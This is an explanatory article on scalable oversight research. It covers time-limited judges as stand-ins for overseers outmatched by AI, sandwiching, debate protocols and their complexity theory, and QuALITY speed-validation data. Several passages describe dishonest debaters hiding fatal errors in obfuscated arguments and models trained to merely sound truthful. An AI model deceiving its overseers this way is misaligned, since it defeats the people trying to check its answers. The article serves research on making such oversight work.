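# Time limits as an experimental stand-in for the gap between overseer and model

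## Why oversight experiments handicap their judges

Time-limited judging is an experimental method in research on how people can supervise artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers ask people questions about a story that takes up to half an hour to read, but give them only 45 seconds, 90 seconds or five minutes with it. In most designs, a model or a pair of debaters helps them. Other readers, who have no time limit, supply the correct answers. The hurried reader stands in for a person who has to supervise an AI system that is better at the task than any human.

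The method belongs to research on scalable oversight. Developers steer language models partly by human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the predictions serve as the reward in the first model's training. This works while people can tell a true answer from a false one. When they can't, the training may produce models that merely sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models that would still work when people can't judge the answers unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may surpass people in most of the skills a task calls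 for.

Such oversight methods are hard to test. To learn whether a procedure lets ordinary people catch the mistakes of a system that surpasses every expert, a laboratory needs someone to check the verdicts people reach with it, and by hypothesis nobody can. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes these as problems where "we don't even know what it means to do a better job". In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could add a second obstacle, that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. Stronger models gradually remove that second obstacle but not the first.

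Some answers are exceptions because a program can check them no matter who produced them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose competition programming and abstract grid puzzles for that reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They treat it as an open hypothesis that their results carry over to work without an automatic check, such as designing scientific experiments.

### Sandwiching

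In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around the marking problem called sandwiching. Researchers try to raise non-experts to expert performance, rather than experts to superhuman performance. The experts can then judge whether the attempt succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues describe a design with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to supervise a model that does it. The model has most or all of that skill or knowledge, but can't be counted on to use it as people want. The experts have whatever the task requires. They join only at the end, to evaluate the result, and until then the non-experts may not use anything the experts have said or written.

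Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician, but also from outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people without medical training can get the model to give only sound advice when they aren't allowed to consult clinicians or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model gives every time and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then judge whether this worked well enough.

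Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it behaves as intended, and then experts check the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. They ultimately want a method whose inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, because there will be no experts to check a superhuman system.

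In Cotra's examples, the non-experts lack a skill, not just time. They cannot write code, or they barely know one of the two languages in a translation. But such experiments are expensive, and suitable combinations of task, model and people are hard to find. Bowman and colleagues therefore allowed a trustworthy answer key to take the experts' place when a task has one. This means an experimenter can also create the sandwich with a task ordinary people are good at, instead of looking for one they are bad at. The experimenter collects people's answers as the key, then handicaps some of the people.

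### Debate and consultancy

Sandwiching is a way of testing, and it doesn't specify how the non-experts use the model. One proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this zero-sum game, and Irving and colleagues say that only experience can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. Many later experimenters assign the answers so that one debater always defends the right one.

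Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison condition. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and then decides. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person using a deployed system is often in a similar position, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Using consultancy as the baseline favors debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it a weak baseline because the adviser has to argue for a falsehood in half the cases. They also ran a version in which the adviser picks the answer, to measure how far a weak judge would amplify mistakes the model already makes.

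### Ways of making the judge weaker

Experimenters have mostly used four handicaps:

- Less time: the judge may consult the whole text, but only for a minute or a few minutes.
- Hidden text: the judge sees only the passages that the debaters choose to quote.
- No expertise: the judge is a layperson in the subject under discussion.
- A smaller model as judge: a weaker language model takes the place of the human.

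In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) added another handicap by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

These handicaps create different kinds of gap between judge and model. A time gap is one the judge could close by working longer. An information gap exists because the experimenter has withheld material. A capability gap, the kind that motivates the field, is a difference in knowledge or skill that remains however long the judge works. Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run difference between people and superhuman systems to extend to mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They argue that experiments should ideally reproduce such differences, not only differences in access to a text.

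These handicaps can overlap. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey of what goes wrong with human ratings, treats hurry as one source of partial observation, because a person who has full information but too little time can in effect have only part of it. A lack of expertise can also be partly a lack of time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had laypeople judge debates about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and consultancy did not raise it. The judges were handicapped by ignorance of the subject, since they had no time limit and no text was hidden from them. Yet a layperson with a month and a good library could probably settle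 many such questions alone, and for that person the gap would have been partly one of time. How much of a gap counts as capability depends on how long a "long time" is and on what the judge may do with it.

### Two readings of a time limit

A time limit in an experiment can represent two different things. One is a real time limit, when reviewers have only minutes and the experiment reproduces their situation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which later papers cite for the term "scalable oversight", describes the problem this way. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers want it to satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody has those hours for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a mess under the rug passes that check. The user is able to judge whether the office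 is clean and lacks only the time.

Ten years later the shortage is worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand.

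The time limit can also stand in for lower ability. The experimenter shortens the time until people fail, so the number of minutes has no meaning of its own. The failure represents that of an overseer who might have weeks and still be unable to follow the system's work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates the two conditions. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental, because people can judge such tasks badly "even given perfect information and extended time". It cites evaluators who missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broader survey, also lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate sources of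 the problem.

A shortage of reviewers' time and a shortage of ability need different remedies. If reviewers are short of time, an organisation can pay for more hours or use the existing ones better. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, so that people would need to judge only a fraction of the debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects careful human oversight to stay too expensive for every action of a very powerful system and describes giving much of the work to cheaper AI judges. Both remedies assume that someone can reach a sound verdict. If an overseer would still reach the wrong verdict after a month of study, a second month would not help.

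One experiment can use both kinds of handicap. Michael and colleagues hid the text from their judges as a stand-in for the gap between overseer and model. They also gave judges a small penalty for each further round of debate, meant as a literal limit, because they wanted to know what debate achieves within the time and attention a real judge has.

### The argument for the stand-in

A literal time limit needs little defence. If reviewers will have five minutes, an experiment with five minutes is about them, give or take the usual worries over whether the task and the people are typical. The stand-in reading takes an argument, which seems to run like this:

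1. The time limit makes people fail at a task they could otherwise do.
2. People without the limit supply the right answers.
3. The limited judge depends on help in the way an outmatched overseer would.
4. A method that works across a time gap also works across a capability gap.

Therefore a method that brings hurried judges to the answers of unhurried ones is likely to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

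Different evidence bears on each premise, and one can fail while the others hold. The first can be tested by comparing the scores of similar people who answer the same questions with and without a time limit. It fails for any question that a quick skim or a keyword search can answer. QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset behind most of these experiments, used tests on hurried readers to screen out such questions. The premise can also fail for a particular person. Bowman and colleagues set aside one participant who did so well alone within five minutes that the time limit was plainly not a handicap. The premise also fails if most judges finish before the limit.

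The evidence for the second premise is that readers who had all the time they wanted agreed with each other. The premise is most secure when the task is well within ordinary competence, as understanding a short story is for an educated adult. This creates a slight tension, because a more ordinary task has a more trustworthy answer key but is less like the work at which people will be outmatched.

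The third premise concerns how judges use their time. A hurried judge can still look up a claim in the text, whereas an overseer less capable than the model may be unable to check anything. If judges learn more from skimming the text than from listening to the debaters, a null result is weak evidence about debate. Michael and colleagues suspected this of earlier experiments with a 90-second limit. A time limit can also distort results in the opposite direction, because it may leave judges less time to question the helper, while an overseer who lacks ability rather than time could question it at length.

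No timed experiment can establish the fourth premise by itself, because every judge in it could have found the answer with another half hour. The evidence has to come from comparisons that test the same method with judges who are short of time, judges who cannot see the text, and judges who lack the skill, and from what psychologists know about hurried judgment. If the premise fails, the experiments would still be informative about reviewers who are pressed for time, which is their literal reading. The premise is open to doubt because hurried and unskilled judges may miss the answer for different reasons. In a reading task, the decisive evidence is often a sentence or two that the hurried judge has not reached and would understand at once if somebody pointed to it. Michael and colleagues warn that some expert knowledge, such as an intuition formed over very many examples, may have no short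 justification. And a judge who lacks the skill to follow a proof or program may look straight at the faulty step and not see the fault.

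## The judge with bounded time in debate theory

Debate theory gives one reason to weaken a judge by limiting its time rather than in some other way. To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The only limit was how long the judge could run.

The judge is restricted to polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. If the power is two, doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of steps. The usual contrast is with exponential growth. If every extra symbol doubles the number of steps, for example, sixty extra symbols multiply it by about a billion billion.

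### What the judge can settle

The class P consists of the questions that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide alone. Irving and colleagues compare this case to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers and a model learns to reproduce them.

The judge can settle more questions if someone supplies an argument to check. Suppose a university wants to fit all its exams into ten days without any student having two at once. Finding such a timetable may take too long, but checking a finished one is quick. Whether one exists is a question in NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. The counterpart in machine learning is a single model that finds solutions people could not have found but can still evaluate.

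A ten-day timetable proves that ten days are enough, but there may be no equally short proof that nine are too few. A second debater can make such a proof unnecessary. Alice submits a ten-day timetable and claims that no shorter one exists, and Bob wins if he produces a nine-day timetable. If Bob plays perfectly and still can't, Alice was right. Formally, the answer to a question *q* is yes if there is an *x* such that for every reply *y* the judge's verdict H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is "true". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which moves the debate up one level in what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

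Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Working that out from scratch can mean searching an exponentially large tree of moves, but two perfect players can settle it by playing a single game, and the judge only needs to know the rules and count the score. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they don't expect trainable models to master all of PSPACE.

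### Counting by halves

A small example shows how debate saves the judge time. Alice says that the word "sea" occurs 31 times in a story of 5,000 words, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has no time to read the story, so Alice has to give a count for each half, say 17 and 14, and the judge checks that they add up to 31. If 31 is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Each round halves the disputed passage, so after ten rounds only about five words are left. The judge reads them and checks Alice's count to see who was right. If Alice's total was correct, she can give correct counts in every round, and Bob can't point to a false one.

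The judge has done ten small sums and read five words. A story twice as long would take one more round, and a million-word story would take eighteen rounds in total.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers up to a given size, where the judge ends by testing a single number. Anyone with half an hour can count how often a word appears in a short story, so the judge in that case lacks only time. But the best method the paper cites for counting the primes with up to *n* binary digits takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any person could carry out. The theory treats both cases as a shortage of computing time, and the same debate procedure makes up for both. This is the best theoretical support for the stand-in argument's fourth premise, that a method which works across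 a time gap also works across a capability gap. The support holds insofar as greater capability amounts to more computation.

The question also has to split into parts that can be judged separately. This is easy when only one number has to be carried over from the first half of the story to the second. For a question like "Why is the captain sad?", a summary of the first half would have to include everything that might matter later, and a letter on the second page may seem unimportant until a funeral on the ninth. Alice can still break her answer into claims: the captain's brother drowned, the letter brought the news, and the captain was cheerful until then. The judge can check each claim against a passage. But Bob may accept all three and answer that the captain is really grieving over the loss of the ship. To decide between the two explanations, the judge has to weigh the whole story, which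 the debate was meant to avoid. Debaters may well help with such a question by pointing to the right passages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When the debaters' time is limited too

Real models also have limited time, but in the original framework an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The judge can consult human judgment, and the number of questions it asks stays constant however long the computation is.

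In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire chain of reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a legal contract, a human rater would see the same number of sentences however long the contract was. This requires Alice to be able to write out the full argument in a form that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step. The result does not cover answers that a model reaches through reasoning no human could follow, even with unlimited patience.

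*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. It represents the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice states the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and then the values at that gate, which is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This result assumes that the debaters are again all-powerful and that the judge makes no mistakes.

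These protocols depend mostly on Bob's ability to find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that in debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest illustration, which they don't regard as a practical threat, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller numbers, though nobody has published its factors. The liar claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The liar can keep splitting the range, and almost every claim the judge checks will be true.

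A correct argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. It may also be long and depend on every step, with an opponent insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, the judge would have needed at least 99 per cent confidence in individual steps to reach the right verdict, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that with bounded debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing resources to verify. Giving the judge another hour would not remove the problem, because the honest debater doesn't know which step the judge should check.

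### Stable arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replied by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and her reward grows with the size of his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth and she gains little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth.

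Bob can now also defeat some honest arguments by doubting many steps at once. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims she puts forward. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects both.

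*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the claim and it is false, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

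Each paper may rest on further evidence that needs the same treatment. With three such levels, Bob's chance in one run is at least one in 64, so the debate has to run many times. If every claim has 99 parts, that is still far fewer runs than the roughly 970,000 branches of the full tree. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not merely on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

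For a story, this gives a rough idea of which questions suit debate. "Some sentence shows that the captain knew" is easy because Alice only has to point to the sentence, but "Nothing in the story suggests that the captain knew" depends on every passage, and one overlooked line can make it false.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, will be available in practice. They use a single untrusted model and cover, among other cases, computations whose result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. If that share is one per cent, the judge can spot-check on the order of a hundred answers instead of checking them all. They suggest making results this robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. Either precaution would also be sensible with hurried judges.

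### Many people with little time each

In a second line of theory, short-lived overseers each do a small part of a long piece of work, so nobody has to judge all of it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who receives a hard question splits it into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model trains on the results, which makes its copies better helpers, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of that person would produce. Each member of the team can look up small parts of a document, so nobody needs to read the whole thing.

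Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and it worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the tasks, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

Ought, a research organisation, worked on that question under the name factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the idea as a person splitting a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time, much as a debate narrows to an easily checked claim. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single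 step of the argument, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

On about fifty claims, this procedure was right 55 per cent of the time when judges saw only the claim, 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and 69 per cent when they saw subclaims as well. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and accuracy fell sharply with other cut-offs. Judges also disagreed widely about single steps. With one set of cut-offs, nine false claims passed, and Ought attributed eight of these errors to steps that were still too complex. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, and the evidence for that was scattered across the review. This claim fails to split for the same reason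 as the question about the captain, even though the whole review was only a page long.

In a more literal test, people worked on mathematical and programming problems in a relay, with ten minutes each before passing on their notes. One participant did best when the notes named a clear next step, but in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading what others had tried. The groups found the problems hard, and the organiser, in a later comment on *solving math problems by relay*, couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software. The test shows little except that people with little time each have to spend some of it catching up.

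### Polynomial time and the stopwatch

Debate theory limits the judge to polynomial time, which restricts how fast the judge's work can grow as the task gets bigger. A 90-second limit is a constant, so the two limits are less alike than the word "time" suggests. An experiment with one time limit and stories of one length can't show how the time a judge needs grows with story length.

Polynomial time is also a very loose limit. A judge who reads a 5,000-word story once for every word in it is still working in polynomial time, although at half an hour per reading that would take 2,500 hours, while the hurried judge can't finish the story once. The hurried judge is closer to the judge in the later results, who inspects only a small part of a long argument. But even a constant number of human judgments can be large. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge samples opinions on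 the disputed step when raters disagree. With the constants in the published protocol, this takes about 20 million samples, even if the final result is no more sensitive than a single judgment. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer samples.

A more serious difference is that hurried people make mistakes. In the halving example, the judge adds correctly and reads five words correctly, but a person with a minute left may do neither. Getting 95 per cent of small steps right would not be enough, because the debaters choose where the debate ends, and a skilled liar would steer it towards the other 5 per cent. The 2023 paper allows for noisy judgments but leaves open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

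*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about how a judge's errors affect training. In ordinary online learning, a limited number of wrong labels leads to roughly that many extra mistakes by the learner. The paper constructs debate cases where each wrong verdict can cause several extra mistakes, and where the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict how a typical hurried judge would affect a typical model.

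They also question whether time is a natural measure of the gap between overseer and model, because they think an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in what it has learned about the world. A model that seems to solve intractable problems has most likely learned regularities in the cases that come up in practice. If so, a judge with less computing time is a poor model of an overseer who lacks knowledge, and a time limit in an experiment has the same defect.

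An experiment that followed the theory would vary the length of the text. The judge might get stories of 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, with one more round of debate and a fixed number of extra seconds for each doubling. The theory predicts that judges' accuracy will hold steady with debate and fall when they work alone. Varying the time limit on the same stories can't test that prediction.

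The experimenter would also need to vary the debaters' preparation time and the kind of question, from counts that split cleanly into smaller parts to interpretations that don't. Giving the dishonest debater a day and the honest one an hour would test whether honesty takes as little work as the 2023 protocols require or whether obfuscation wins. The judges should also rule on the final small steps separately, with no time limit, because mistakes there would show that something other than the time limit made them weak.

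## Speed validation: questions that cannot be answered by skimming

QuALITY tested every question on readers under a time limit. It collected these results for a different purpose, but they are the best evidence on the stand-in argument's first premise, that the time limit makes people fail.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand a long text as a whole. They wanted questions from people who had read the entire text. The best-known earlier dataset of this kind took its questions from summaries of books and films, and most of those questions asked "who" or "what". *QuALITY* uses 381 texts. About three quarters are stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free books, and most of the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate*. The texts average 5,159 tokens including punctuation marks, which is probably closer to 4,000 words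 than 5,000.

Twenty-two freelance writers wrote the questions, and half of them had taught English or literature at a high school or college. A writer was paid $12.50 to read a text and write ten questions about it, each with four options. A question earned another $1.20 if most readers without a time limit chose the writer's answer, most of them found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most readers with a time limit got it wrong. Writers earned this bonus on 42 per cent of their questions. After each round they also learned which wrong options had seemed most tempting. They could earn the bonus by asking about something spread across the whole story, but they could also earn it by including a very plausible wrong option.

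### Forty-five seconds with a story

Pang and colleagues call the test on hurried readers speed validation. For each question, it went like this:

1. The reader sees the question and the four options, without the text, for as long as they like.
2. They press a button, which brings up the text and starts a 45-second countdown. They can skim the text or search it for words, and they can answer at any moment.
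3. After 40 seconds the text disappears, and the reader has five seconds left to choose an option.
4. When the time runs out, the page moves on. A blank answer counts as wrong.

In slides for a 2022 talk, Pang and colleagues said an average text takes 25 minutes to read. At that pace, readers could get through less than 3 per cent of it in 40 seconds, so they had to search. The limit applied only to their time with the text. They could think about the question and choose a search term for as long as they wanted before pressing the button.

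Five people answered each question under these conditions. They came from the 45 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test that 148 people took. Workers earned $2.25 for a set of ten questions, each about a different text, plus 20 cents for every correct answer. A blind guess therefore earned five cents on average.

One question in ten was a catch question, which the researchers wrote to be answerable within the time limit. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a reader could find by searching for the words, or it might offer one sensible option and three absurd ones. Someone clicking at random would get a quarter of these right. The readers got 83.8 per cent right, so most of them were clearly trying. Some of the questions they missed may have been faulty, since nobody checked them with unhurried readers. If the questions were sound, the misses suggest that some failures on the real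 questions also came from fumbled searches and late clicks. Catch questions don't identify readers who searched honestly, found nothing and then guessed, as the instructions told them to.

Hurried readers answered 48.2 per cent of the writers' questions correctly, while people from the same pool with no time limit chose the accepted answer 91.2 per cent of the time. The limit lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, so on average the premise holds.

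The hurried readers answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly, but some of those answers were guesses. If each reader either found the answer or picked one of the four options at random, they found it about 31 per cent of the time, because 31 plus a quarter of the remaining 69 is about 48. Even this may be too high, since people can rule out some options by common sense. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested on only the questions and options scored 43.3 per cent.

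The average also includes many questions that hurried readers could answer. Pang and colleagues labelled a question HARD if at most two of its five hurried readers got it right. The label covers 3,360 of the 6,737 questions in the finished dataset. For the other half, most of the readers given 45 seconds chose the right answer, so the premise fails if the experimenter uses the majority's answer. HARD questions make up 55 per cent of those about Gutenberg stories, 40 per cent of those about *Slate* articles and 26 per cent of those about other non-fiction. Perhaps stories leave more to inference, while articles more often state their point in words a reader would think to search for.

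### A stand-in for a weak model

Pang and colleagues used a time limit to find questions that a model couldn't answer from a few extracted sentences. Most language models of the time could take in only a few hundred words, so researchers commonly had a program pick out the sentences that best matched the question and show the model only those. Pang and colleagues reasoned that if a person could find an answer quickly by skimming or keyword search, a model could probably find it by extraction.

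Pang and colleagues adapted the idea from adversarial data collection, in which people write questions that a particular model gets wrong. Models did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned very little from seeing a model fail, so the researchers used the same strategy while "replacing models with humans", as they put it in their slides.

The hurried reader was thus originally a substitute for a weak machine. A year later, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with QuALITY questions so that they would need a model's help, and the hurried reader now represented a weak human supervising a strong machine. The original purpose required only that a quick search fail, but an experiment on oversight needs a person who can't judge the answer, and a failed search is only one reason a person might be unable to. The HARD label also doesn't show that people will fail with five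 minutes, which is enough to read a fifth of an average text or to run many more searches than the original time limit allowed.

The filter picked out questions that were harder for the models of 2021. The best model scored 55.4 per cent on the test questions overall and 46.1 per cent on the HARD ones. But the best model without the text also did worse on HARD questions, scoring 43.3 per cent overall and 38.2 per cent on the HARD ones. Trouble finding the right snippet can't explain that difference, because this model had no text to search. Some questions were probably labelled HARD because a wrong option looked more plausible than the right one.

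In another test, Pang and colleagues had the extraction program search for text that matched the correct answer instead of the question. Given about 300 words selected this way, the best model scored 78.3 per cent overall and 77.7 per cent on HARD questions. This is weak evidence because the selection partly gave the answer away, but it is consistent with the suspicion that many HARD questions are ordinary reading questions once the reader has found the right passage.

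Unhurried readers also rated how much of the text each question required. For HARD questions, 26 per cent of ratings were "at least a third of the passage" or more, compared with 22 per cent for the others. Nearly a fifth of ratings for HARD questions were "only a sentence or two". Readers often disagreed in these ratings, but the small difference between the two groups suggests that the HARD label is a poor guide to whether a question requires understanding the whole story.

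Models have since become much better at these questions. New York University's *QuALITY* leaderboard lists a September 2024 system that combined retrieval with OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored 77.3 per cent on the HARD test questions. In the same year, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reported 90.5 per cent on QuALITY for the company's largest model.

Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, tested a model on 179 QuALITY questions and varied how much of the text it was given. It scored 79.3 per cent with the whole text, 70.4 per cent with the five snippets that best matched the question, and 81.0 per cent with longer connected passages that made up about a quarter of a typical text. On the HARD questions alone, each score was one or two points lower. In this small sample, a crude choice of snippets lowered the model's accuracy, but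 the HARD label barely predicted which questions it would miss.

The questions are as difficult for people with 45 seconds as they were in 2021. That level of difficulty matters for oversight experiments, and the estimate of it depends on who the readers were and on chance in how they voted.

### The same clock with practised readers

Pang and colleagues collected the answers in six rounds. The time limit was 45 seconds throughout, but hurried readers' average accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last. If, as before, we assume that they either found the answer or guessed blindly, the share they found rose from 19 to 45 per cent.

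Pang and colleagues think the readers probably developed better ways of searching, but other things changed too. The researchers removed 11 workers for poor accuracy on the untimed task, most of them after the first or second round. They raised the bonus for a correct answer from 18 to 20 cents after the first round. A second group of writers joined, and some of the original writers left. Feedback to the writers should have worked in the opposite direction, since it was meant to help them write harder questions. Pang and colleagues don't separate these effects, so the 19-point rise can't be attributed to learning alone.

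It does show that a 45-second limit doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. A reader who learns to search for an unusual name from the answer options, instead of a common word from the question, judges better in the same time. If the judges in an oversight experiment improve this way, the gap between judge and model shrinks during the experiment.

The meaning of the HARD label also changed between rounds. Suppose every reader has the average chance of answering a question correctly. At the first round's average of 39.5 per cent, at least three of five readers would get it wrong about 69 per cent of the time. At the last round's 58.4 per cent, this would happen about 35 per cent of the time, so the same question would be about half as likely to receive the label. Pang and colleagues released a batch number for every question, so an experimenter could favour questions that practised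 readers got wrong.

Practice had a smaller effect in a later experiment. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with QuALITY texts, with or without help. Accuracy in each condition rose by about four points between a judge's first ten tasks and last ten. The researchers varied the order in which judges rotated through the conditions, so that practice wouldn't favour one condition. If everyone had worked alone first and with help afterwards, some of the improvement from practice would have looked like a benefit of the help.

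### Five votes are a noisy measurement

Even without any learning, five answers are too few to measure a question's difficulty well. Suppose each hurried reader has a 60 per cent chance of getting a certain question right, and that the five answers are independent. Then:

- The chance that nobody gets it right is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent.
- The chance that exactly one reader does is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or about 8 per cent.
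- The chance that exactly two do is 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³, or about 23 per cent.

Together these make about 32 per cent, so nearly a third of such questions would be labelled HARD even though a typical hurried reader is more likely than not to answer them correctly. A question that each reader has only a 40 per cent chance of answering correctly would fail to get the label equally often.

Independence here means that, for a given chance of a correct answer, one reader's success doesn't make another's more likely. If all the readers search for the same misleading word, their chance of answering correctly falls, but the assumption still holds. The readers' level of practice may violate it, because the five readers of a question all answered in the same round and may all have been beginners.

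Because of these errors, new hurried readers should do better on HARD questions than the original readers did. Questions got the label partly because they were difficult and partly because their five readers happened to do badly, and five new readers won't, on average, have the same bad luck.

An invented set of 300 questions gives an idea of the size of the effect. Hurried readers have a 20 per cent chance of answering each of the first hundred correctly, a 50 per cent chance for each of the second hundred and a 75 per cent chance for each of the third. Their average accuracy is 48 per cent, as in the real data. Five votes per question would label about 94, 50 and 10 questions from the three groups as HARD, again about half of the total. The readers whose votes decided the label would have got about 23 per cent of the HARD questions right, while new readers with the same skill and the same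 45 seconds would get 33 per cent. On the remaining questions, accuracy would fall from 75 to 64 per cent. The real questions presumably have a different mix of difficulties, so the size of the rise will differ, but its direction doesn't depend on these numbers.

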